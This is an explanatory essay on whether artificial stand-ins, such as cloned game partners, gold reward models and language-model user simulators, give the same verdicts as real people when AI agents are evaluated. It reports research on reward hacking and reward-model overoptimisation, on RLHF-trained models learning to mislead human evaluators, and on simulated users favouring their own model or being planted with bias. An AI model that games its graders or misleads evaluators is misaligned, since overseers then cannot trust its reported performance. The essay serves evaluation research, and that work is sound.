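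A developer who uses a proxy to choose between agents needs it to rank them correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by ranking five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with people, then ranking them again with a cloned proxy. The methods were self-play and four that train agents with varied partners (FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE).

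| Kitchen | Partner | MEP | FCP | HSP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | Proxy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | Proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

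r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. In Counter Circuit, MEP and HSP each move two places, so Σ d² is 8 and r = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. In Coordination Ring, r is 0.90.

These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. With only five methods, a random order would reach 0.60 or more about 17% of the time, and 0.90 or more about 4% of the time. Much of the agreement also comes from self-play being last in every row. Without it, the correlations fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.60 to 0.20. In Counter Circuit, the proxy reversed the order of the three methods that did best with people, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the method that came third with people.

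The poor result in Counter Circuit fits the 2019 finding that clones play badly there. Still, this is one experiment with two kitchens, and the ranks don't show how large the differences are. If people scored about the same with the top three methods, the order of those methods could be partly due to chance.

Wang and colleagues had better results with a different kind of artificial partner. They trained agents with extra rewards for particular events in the game, then selected a set that called for different responses from a teammate. The rankings with these partners, which were trained without human data, correlated with the human ones at 0.90 and 1.00. Partners trained by ordinary self-play gave the lowest correlations, at 0.70 and 0.10. Wang and colleagues were testing their own proposed method, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

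That last result is a reason for caution about a common remedy, which is to test with more skilled partners. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) acknowledges that proxies are limited when they are trained on little human data, and adds a second test with expert AI partners. These partners play the cooking game better, but skill alone doesn't make them more like people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which uses the cooperative card game Hanabi, tries to make proxies both skilled and human-like by improving cloned policies with reinforcement learning while keeping them close to human play. Its developers checked the improved proxies partly by pairing them with clones. Good scores in those games show that the proxies still work well with clones, but the clones could share errors with them.

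### Where practice stands in 2026

Researchers still use cloned proxies and the 2019 recordings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 700 papers have used *Overcooked* to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. They build their own proxies from Carroll and colleagues' data, split 70 to 30 instead of in half. The smaller part, used for testing, contains three to five games per kitchen, so each proxy built from it represents at most ten people.

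Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent. Each person played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Their new method, which trains agents with many partners in many kitchens, scored highest both with the proxies and with people.

In May, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a fuller comparison in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They tested seven methods in all five kitchens, first with cloned proxies and then with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games without knowing which agent they were playing with. The new method, which trains an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain situations, came first in every kitchen, both with the proxies and with the people.

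This is good evidence that a proxy can detect a large lead, and the new method seems to have had such a lead in at least some kitchens. When Kang and colleagues paired agents with separately trained copies from the same method, their own method averaged 316 points in Coordination Ring and the runner-up averaged 175. Agreement about such a clear winner is weak evidence that a proxy can separate closer competitors, which the proxy failed to do in Counter Circuit in the 2023 experiment. There may also be a selection effect, because a paper that introduces a new method is easier to publish if the method wins with both proxies and people.

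In October, Simmons and colleagues wrote that researchers "rarely" test directly whether rankings with AI partners of any kind, including clones, predict rankings with people. They plan to have 100 people play the spacecraft game alone and with each of four types of agent, then compare how the agents rank with people and in simulation. In simulation, the top three types averaged 251.7, 250.8 and 244.4 across all partners, and the fourth averaged 227.7. The top three scores are close enough that a different order with people could easily be chance, so the study will mainly show whether the fourth type also does worst with people.

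## What can be learned from an artificial human whose policy is known?

Researchers can't calculate how far a cloned policy is from a real player's policy, because they don't know the player's policy. In a known-answer test, they instead write the policy of an artificial human, use it to generate data, fit models to the data, and measure how far each model is from that policy.

An artificial human with a known policy gives researchers more information than recordings of people do. Because they know its entropy, they can split a model's cross-entropy into the artificial human's randomness and the model's error. They can calculate the KL divergence in both directions, even for situations absent from the data. They can also train a "gold standard" assistant with the artificial human itself, as Carroll and colleagues did with their proxy.

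### Recovery studies

Cognitive scientists use known-answer tests to check their methods before they draw conclusions about real participants. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes two kinds. One is parameter recovery, in which researchers simulate choices from a model with known settings, fit the same model to those choices, and compare the fitted settings with the true ones. In the paper's example, a simulated learner with a learning rate and a β like the one in the Boltzmann formula chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one that pays out 20% of the time and one that pays out 80% of the time. Across 1,000 such learners, the fits recovered β best when it was between 1 and 10.

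Large values of β are hard to recover because they all produce nearly the same behaviour. Suppose someone chooses between options worth 1 and 0. With β = 1 they pick the better option 73% of the time, and with β = 2 they pick it 88% of the time, so 100 choices are usually enough to tell the two apart. With β = 8 and β = 10, the figures are 99.97% and 99.995%, so in both cases they will almost certainly pick the better option all 100 times.

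In model recovery, researchers generate data from each of several models, fit all the models to every dataset, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot-machine task. The simplest model, which ignores the payouts, always fit its own data best, but the most complex model did so only 30% of the time. A researcher with real data needs the reverse probability, which is the chance that the best-fitting model generated the data. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, that chance is 97% when the most complex model fits best, but only 54% when the simplest does, because the simplest model often fits the other models' data best too.

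*How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.948 between true and recovered learning rates over 200 simulated datasets, and its models could be told apart perfectly. Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a "best-case scenario", since the data come from the same model that the researchers then fit. When they gave the simulated learner a bias towards one side and fitted a model without that bias, they recovered both the learning rate and β much less accurately.

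### An artificial cook

In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) used an artificial human to test a way of cloning policies from little data. They assumed that people are closer to optimal than to random, so they initialized a neural network with the weights of an agent trained by self-play in *Overcooked*, then trained it further on recorded play. The usual method of starting with random weights roughly amounts to assuming that people act at random until there is data to the contrary.

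The "ground truth human proxy" is a short program. At every time step, it picks the next task greedily, plans how to do it, and takes the first action in the plan. It has three settings: the probability of waiting instead of acting, the noise in its movements, and the noise in its choice of task. These settings were fitted to recordings of real players in three different ways.

| Artificial cook fitted to | Probability of waiting | Other noise | Cross-entropy | Reward fraction |
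|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's waiting time | 0.50 | None | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| People's actions | 0.45 | Some | 1.81 | 0.32 |
| People's reward | 0.04 | Some | 3.19 | 0.81 |

(Oddly, the cook fitted to people's actions predicted them less well than the cook fitted only to their waiting time, so the fitting procedure probably didn't find the best settings.)

In the main experiments, the first cook played one game of 400 time steps with a copy of itself in each of 40 randomly generated kitchens. The researchers then tested the clones in five other kitchens, ranging from the easiest to the hardest. They gave the clones the full state of the game, because hand-picked features like those used in 2019 would be hard to design for so many kitchens.

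| Clone | Loss in the test kitchens | Reward when paired with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Started from random weights | 1.60 | Zero in all five |
| Started from self-play | 1.70 | Much closer to the artificial cook's |
| Started from self-play, only the last layer trained further | 1.61 | Higher still, especially in harder kitchens |

The plain clone had the lowest loss but never delivered a soup. It did some of the early tasks and then got stuck. The self-play agent without further training performed too well, earning far more than the artificial cook and never waiting.

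### Why the losses were so similar

The artificial cook waits in about 55% of time steps. Real players wait about as often, probably because the game runs too fast for them to do something useful at every step. The researchers split the loss by whether the cook had waited and found that the plain clone overestimated the probability of waiting. On the steps where the cook waited, the clone's loss was lower than that of the cook's own policy.

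This could hide a lack of skill. Suppose a cook waits half the time and otherwise takes the planned action. Model 1 always gives waiting a probability of 0.6 and each of the other five actions 0.08, whatever the planned action is, so its expected loss is 1.52. Model 2 gives waiting 0.5, the action it predicts is planned 0.48, and each of the other four 0.005. If its prediction of the plan is right 65% of the time, its expected loss is 1.51. The losses are almost equal, even though Model 1 moves at random and Model 2 usually moves towards the next task.

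Knowing the true policy also shows how poor all these losses are. If the artificial cook waits half the time and its plan never involves a random choice, its entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69. A model that ignored the kitchen and always gave waiting a probability of 0.55 and every other action 0.09 would have a loss of about 1.41. If the published losses are in nats, as is usual, all three clones predicted the cook's actions in new kitchens less well than this constant guess. The small differences between their losses matter much less than the gap of at least 0.9 between each loss and the cook's entropy.

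Yang, Carroll and Dragan conclude that it isn't obvious how to judge a human model, because models with the same loss can behave completely differently. They think similarity in reward may be a better measure, but a model that had memorised the recorded games would earn the same reward as the people in them. Of their own artificial cooks, the one with the most human-like reward almost never chooses to wait, and it predicts people's actions by far the worst.

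### A model in place of the annotator

Researchers use the same design to study human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train a chatbot to score well with it. If they optimise the chatbot too much for this score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements.

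In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

The simplest method they tried is best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence from the original chatbot to the resulting one is K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score changes by

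α√K − βK

where α and β depend on things like the size of the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.00 when n is about 148. It falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Finding such a regularity with human annotators would have been very expensive.

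The design assumes that annotators are perfectly consistent, since the gold model always prefers the answer it scores higher. It may also make the proxies look too good or too similar to the gold model, because all of them are the same kind of network. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the analogy on the grounds that a small network can't fully reproduce a large one, just as a reward model generally can't fully reproduce human judgement. But according to Gao and colleagues, the main limitation is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition, while people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

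The assumption about consistency can change the result. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, optimised chatbots using feedback from crowdworkers, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their choices flipped at random, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, the chatbots improved and then got worse. With GPT-4 they only improved, so a developer who relied on it would have optimised for too long. (Inconsistency can't be the only cause of overoptimisation, since the gold model of 2022 was perfectly consistent and still produced it.)

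The noisy pool imitated human annotators better than GPT-4 did, but training with its feedback produced a worse chatbot. People preferred the chatbot trained with GPT-4's feedback to a reference model 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the one trained with the pool's feedback.

### What real raters and stronger judges found

People can be fooled in a way that a gold model can't capture. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely made the programs more correct, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A gold score based on their approval would have shown an improvement.

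*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation had used simulated annotators, because people are expensive and can't give scores quickly enough during training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real ratings instead. They took existing texts that several people had rated, such as summaries and translations, gave more weight to those that a proxy scored highly, and measured how much the average human rating rose. They predicted this gain with the formula A√K + BK, which has the same form as the best-of-n law. For summaries, the average error was 0.017 at K = 0.1, where the average gain was 0.215. Leaving out the BK term raised the error to 0.031.

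This only weakly supports the 2022 law, though. Choi and colleagues prove that the formula holds approximately for almost any proxy when optimisation is light enough, and they tested it mostly up to K = 0.1 and sometimes up to 0.2. Picking the better of two answers gives K = 0.19, so their results can't show whether human ratings eventually fall as the gold model's scores did.

Other recent work uses stronger language models as judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. A weaker judge graded the answers during training, and a panel of three leading models checked them afterwards. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. In medicine, the share of newly earned points that the whole panel rejected rose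 from 39% to 65% over training with the weaker judge. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

But the panel's verdict also depended on what its judges were asked to assess. Even with the stronger training judge, panel judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while those who assessed overall quality without it preferred the original. Researchers therefore still have to decide what graders should assess, even when they have a better stand-in for human graders.

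In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that their gold judge's score on science questions fell 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. They treat the divergence as evidence of overoptimisation but don't interpret its size, because either judge may be biased. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. In that model, a constant bias shifts the whole curve without changing its shape, but a bias that grows as the answers change could bend it. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their test alone can't rule out a growing bias.

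### Programs as hidden policies

*Overcooked* clones output probabilities, but a policy can also be an ordinary computer program. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct such programs from their behaviour. The benchmark has 75 hidden programs, all written by language models, that play five games, including poker and a version of Snake. The model being tested is shown the hidden program's play and can also write its own opponents to provoke informative behaviour, much as an experimenter designs a new task for a participant. It then submits a program that should act the same way.

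The score is based on how far the reconstructed program's actions are from the hidden program's in games not used for the reconstruction. In poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden program bets 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one. Some reconstructions were essentially perfect. GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08 with different software and more time to reason, so these figures are not firm limits on what the models can do.

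The results varied a lot by game. In Halite, a game about controlling territory, GPT-5.4-mini closed 73% of the distance and beat GPT-5, the best model overall. Part of this variation is noise. When the researchers ran one model five times on the same programs, the programs it found hard were roughly the same each time in poker but overlapped very little between runs in Halite. Writing test opponents mainly helped the stronger models, which designed better experiments.

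An exact answer makes these scores much easier to interpret than scores on human recordings. But the scores still cover only situations that came up in play, and two different programs can behave almost identically in those situations. Also, unlike the hidden programs, people may well change their strategy when someone studies them.

### Do people resemble the artificial human?

A successful known-answer test shows that a method works on the artificial human. To conclude that it works on people, we also need to know that people resemble the artificial human in the ways that matter to the method, and the test provides no evidence of this.

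The method tested with the artificial cook of 2022 assumes that people are closer to optimal than to random, which is true of the cook by design because it is an efficient planner that also waits half the time. Yang, Carroll and Dragan point out that the cook earns far less than the self-play agent, so they don't expect it to favour their method more than real people would. But much of that shortfall comes from waiting. A real player might also misunderstand the recipe or keep taking an inefficient route, and starting from optimal play might help less with those mistakes.

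The cook also lacks some of what makes people hard to model. The researchers simulated data from 20 pairs of participants, but all 40 had the same policy, and none learned during a game or adapted to their partner. The cook also fits real players poorly. If people wait in 55% of steps, the constant guess that ignores the kitchen would predict their actions with a loss of about 1.41, lower than the cook's 1.62.

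Failure in a known-answer test is often more informative than success. If a method can't recover a simple, fixed policy from plenty of data, it will probably struggle with people, who are more complicated. But a method might fail only because it depends on something the artificial human lacks. For example, a model that learns from people's earlier moves would gain nothing from them if the artificial human had no memory.

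A method's success is more convincing if it has been tested with several artificial humans that differ in ways that could affect it. Suppose one cook plans efficiently and another follows a clumsy routine. If starting from optimal play helps with both, we no longer need to know which of them people resemble more. If it helps only with the planner, we have learned what to look for in recordings of real players. Yang, Carroll and Dragan tried all three of their cooks in preliminary experiments and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the three cooks are versions of one planner with different settings, so they share its main assumptions.

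Real people may differ from every artificial human that researchers build, however many they build. If every simulated cook ignores what its partner does, a method that works with all of them could still fail with people who adapt to their partner. Researchers could add a cook that adapts, but they would have to decide how quickly it learns and what it notices, and they would need data from real people to check those choices.

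## Do language models playing users give the same verdicts as real users?

Developers of conversational agents often have a language model play the user, because nobody can write out by hand the policy of, say, a customer who wants a refund. Unlike an artificial human's policy, the model's policy is unknown, and usually nobody has fitted it to recordings of the people it stands in for. Only a comparison with real users can show whether its verdicts on agents are right. In the comparisons published so far, tests with simulated users have often given the wrong success rate for an agent, usually one that is too high. They have ranked agents more accurately, at least when some agents are much better than others.

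### How τ-bench tests an agent

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one of them, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for particular models, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The agent doesn't see this brief. It has the company's policies and tools for searching and changing the database, and it must find out the rest by talking to the customer. Afterwards, a program gives the agent 1 if the database exactly matches the one correct final state and the agent's messages contain any information the task asks for. Otherwise the agent gets 0.

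A simulated user can write the customer's messages, rate the agent, or both. In τ-bench it only writes the messages, but they still affect the agent's score. If the simulated customer doesn't mention the thermostat, the agent will probably fail.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

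The agent passed the automatic check 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, passing up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode". In one task, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, and later thanked the agent for its help. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's.

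The simulators also generally rated the agent higher than people did. In a survey after each conversation, GPT-5.1's ratings of how human-like the agent was were higher by 55% of the scale's length, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People disagreed with the automatic check too. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. They disagreed partly because the check and the survey measure different things. When company policy forbids a refund, an agent that refuses one leaves the database in the correct state, but the customer gets no refund. Of the conversations in which people said that policy had prevented success, 81% passed the check. People can also be wrong. For example, a customer who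 hears that an exchange has gone through may not notice that the agent chose the wrong item. Some τ-bench tasks are also faulty. The figures of 63.6% and 77.8% therefore measure how often the agent passed the check, not how often it satisfied the customer.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores out of 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four of the scores compare behaviour. For each measured behaviour, such as the percentage of polite messages, the score is

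100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o's 49% and people's 15.3% give a politeness score of 48.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and average these differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The score is 100 minus this average (the outcome error) in percentage points. The sixth score is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

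The table shows the scores for three simulators. The "People" column compares the three groups of participants with each other to give a human ceiling.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (such as length and politeness) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 26.4 |
| Information (how much, how early) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 74.1 | 71.2 |
| Clarification (questions, doubt, certainty) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
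| Reaction to errors (such as anger) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 59.9 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 66.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 72.7 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.1** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, though it was well below the human figure. The ranking depends on weighting all six scores equally, but outcomes matter most for forecasting how often an agent will succeed with people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outcome error was 8.1 points, the same as when one group of people is compared with another, but it ranked 28th on the index. GPT-3.5-turbo ranked higher with an outcome error of 33.9 points.

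The researchers also tried to make a simulator more human by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but, puzzlingly, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

More than half of that fall came from the score for reactions to errors, which is very sensitive to rare words. Emotional language appeared in 1.3% of people's messages. With the new prompt, the simulator's rate dropped from 1.3% to 0.7%, so by the formula its score for emotion fell from 100 to 70. The share of its messages containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, but its score for dashes fell only from 5.6 to 4.6. The rise in outcome error from 18 to 29 points is better evidence that the prompt backfired. Zhou and colleagues call this a small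 initial experiment and don't conclude that prompting can't work.

The behaviour scores come from matching words and patterns, which is transparent but crude. The "reaction to errors" score counts angry words anywhere in the conversation, so a customer angry about a broken kettle raises it even if the agent has made no mistake. Message length counts towards both style and information.

Using these participants as the reference is also a choice. They were playing a role and had no real refund at stake. GPT-5 also screened their conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which GPT-5 judged that the person had followed the brief and answered the survey responsibly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Real customers are probably less orderly than the participants who remained, so the gap between simulators and real customers may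 be larger than the index indicates.

### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the error from using simulated customers isn't constant, so developers can't correct an agent's score by subtracting a fixed number of points. They first changed only the simulator on all 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

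They then chose 18 of the tasks to try with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To get a range of difficulty, they had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successes. On average, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% of the time with the American participants. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time with the Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

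Some of this pattern would have appeared even if GPT-4o behaved exactly like a person, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to compare the simulator with people. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. The hardest group therefore probably includes tasks that the agent failed by chance and would do better on with any new customer. Likewise, the easiest group probably includes tasks that it would do worse on. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a task with a 31% success rate would fail five times in a row only 16% of the time. Fresh runs of the simulator on the chosen tasks would have shown how much luck explains.

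These results are compatible with those from the 451 people. In both studies, simulated customers usually made the agent look better on average. An average can be too high even if the figure for the hardest tasks is too low. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared because the studies used different agents, tasks and simulators.

The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, ordered from the best match to the worst. The outcome error is the average difference between their outcomes and the simulator's across the six difficulty levels.

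| Participants | Outcome error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, with outcome errors of 11.7 and 20.3 respectively. The difference in success remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. They recruited only white people for the first group and only Black people for the second, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The 50.6% success rate is almost identical to the simulator's 50.0%, which shows that errors at different levels of difficulty can cancel out in an average.

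When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, the outcome error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. When the customer was a person, they usually blamed the customer, who might have misunderstood something or followed only part of the brief. A real service has to cope with such mistakes, and a developer who studied only the simulated failures would see fewer of them.

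### Newer models and models trained as users

With newer simulators, an agent's score still depends on which model plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent on 375 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which customers can sometimes use tools too. The agent's average score was 64.4% with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and 79.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

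Jain and Sandhu compare simulators with their written instructions rather than with real people. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had broken an instruction, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Giving information early barely changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in the conversations that succeeded. The success rate can therefore stay about the same while the test becomes easier than its designers intended. Real customers also volunteer information, so a simulator that followed its instructions perfectly would be unrealistic. Some mistakes do affect the result. For a Japanese version of the benchmark, *J-tau* (2026) compares candidate simulators by having another model look for their errors. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, one candidate made an error serious enough to affect the result in 23.9% of conversations,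 and another in 50.0%.

These problems may arise because developers train most chat models to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. Some researchers therefore train models on the user's side of conversations, but early results on τ-bench were poor. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to simulate users or to sound human, and the models' indices ranged from 46.9 to 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complicated briefs. At least three of the four were small models, so the results may reflect size more than this kind of training.

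Training looks more favourable when the models compared are the same size. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained models on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had a cross-entropy of 1.19 nats per token (a word or part of a word) on people's messages, where lower is better. A model of the same size that had only been told to act like a user scored 2.73.

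They also trained a version that rates the assistant before writing each message. Its ratings correlated at 0.45 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.42 for the untrained model and 0.49 for the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had produced the reference ratings by reading the real conversations, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself. Naous and colleagues also compared ratings on conversations that the users had rated themselves, and the trained models again did better than untrained ones of the same size.

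Another project, *Socio-Foundation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate individuals. The trained model scored about 11 points higher than the original on the project's own collection of tests.

### Do simulators at least rank agents correctly?

A developer choosing between two agents may not care if a simulator overstates both success rates, as long as it ranks the better agent first. Suppose Agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and Agent B with 55%. If both score 12 points higher with simulated customers, A still ranks first. But if B is bad at asking questions, it may benefit more from simulated customers who volunteer everything. If B gains 20 points while A gains 12, B ranks first, with 75% to A's 72%.

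Neither of the τ-bench studies with people can show which of these happens, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with nine assistants. They asked for help with maths problems or with writing emails, stories and blog posts, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the users, and used it again to rate the assistants.

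When the simulator had basic instructions, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. When it also had a profile of each user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. For maths, the most useful profile described the person's interaction style, such as the length of their messages and how they gave feedback.

These figures may overstate how well the simulator ranks assistants. They come from 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one of three difficulty levels or one of three document types. If both people and simulators give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation rises even if they disagree about the assistants. The profiles also came from the original conversations. Someone who had to keep correcting a weak assistant might get a profile of a person who corrects a lot, which could make the simulated user judge the same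 assistant more harshly.

Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. This suggests that most of the disagreement in maths comes from how GPT-4o rates a conversation, while more of the disagreement in writing comes from how it behaves as a user.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on their own work, such as web apps and games, instead of playing a role. Six simulators replayed the sessions with nine agents. The researchers based the reference ranking on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label whether users accepted, corrected or rejected the work.

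They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the benchmark's name), which is the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator, which used the SimulatorArena method, scored 0.67, meaning it ordered 30 pairs as real users did and 6 the opposite way. The simulator whose overall behaviour was most like real users' scored 0.44, with 26 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. The difference of four pairs could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most realistic simulator ranks agents best. MIMESIS-9B, which its developers had trained to act as a user, scored lowest of the six simulators. Claude labelled both the real and the simulated reactions, so any consistent mistakes it made could make the agreement look better than it is.

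Other comparisons also suggest that more realistic simulators do not always give more accurate verdicts. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used 483 of the human conversations from the study with 451 people. They found that simulation methods ranked differently on resemblance to people than on agreement about the agent's successes and failures. For search engines, *SimEval-IR* (2026) reports that simulators that clicked about as far down the results as real users tended to rank the engines better, while a classifier-based realism score barely predicted ranking quality in the pooled data. However, those rankings were compared with relevance judgements, not the verdicts of live users.

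A simulator can also be biased towards one agent without seeming unrealistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, including an instruction to excuse a particular agent's mistakes. None of the four earlier evaluation methods they tried reliably detected this favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own method detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults.

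This favouritism seems to occur even without anyone deliberately introducing it. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle people's emotions, uses Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users, and each gave a higher score to its own model. Their rankings still correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking based on human judgements. Most of the disagreement involved a few models, and the top two in the human ranking were mid-table with both simulators.

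Using several simulators can reveal this sort of bias, but not biases they all share. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports τ²-bench results for four agents with three simulators. Changing the simulator moved one agent's score on the shop tasks from 57.0% to 80.7%, but the ranking of the four agents on the telecom tasks stayed the same. The stable ranking is encouraging, but if all three simulators volunteer too much information, they could all wrongly favour the same agent.

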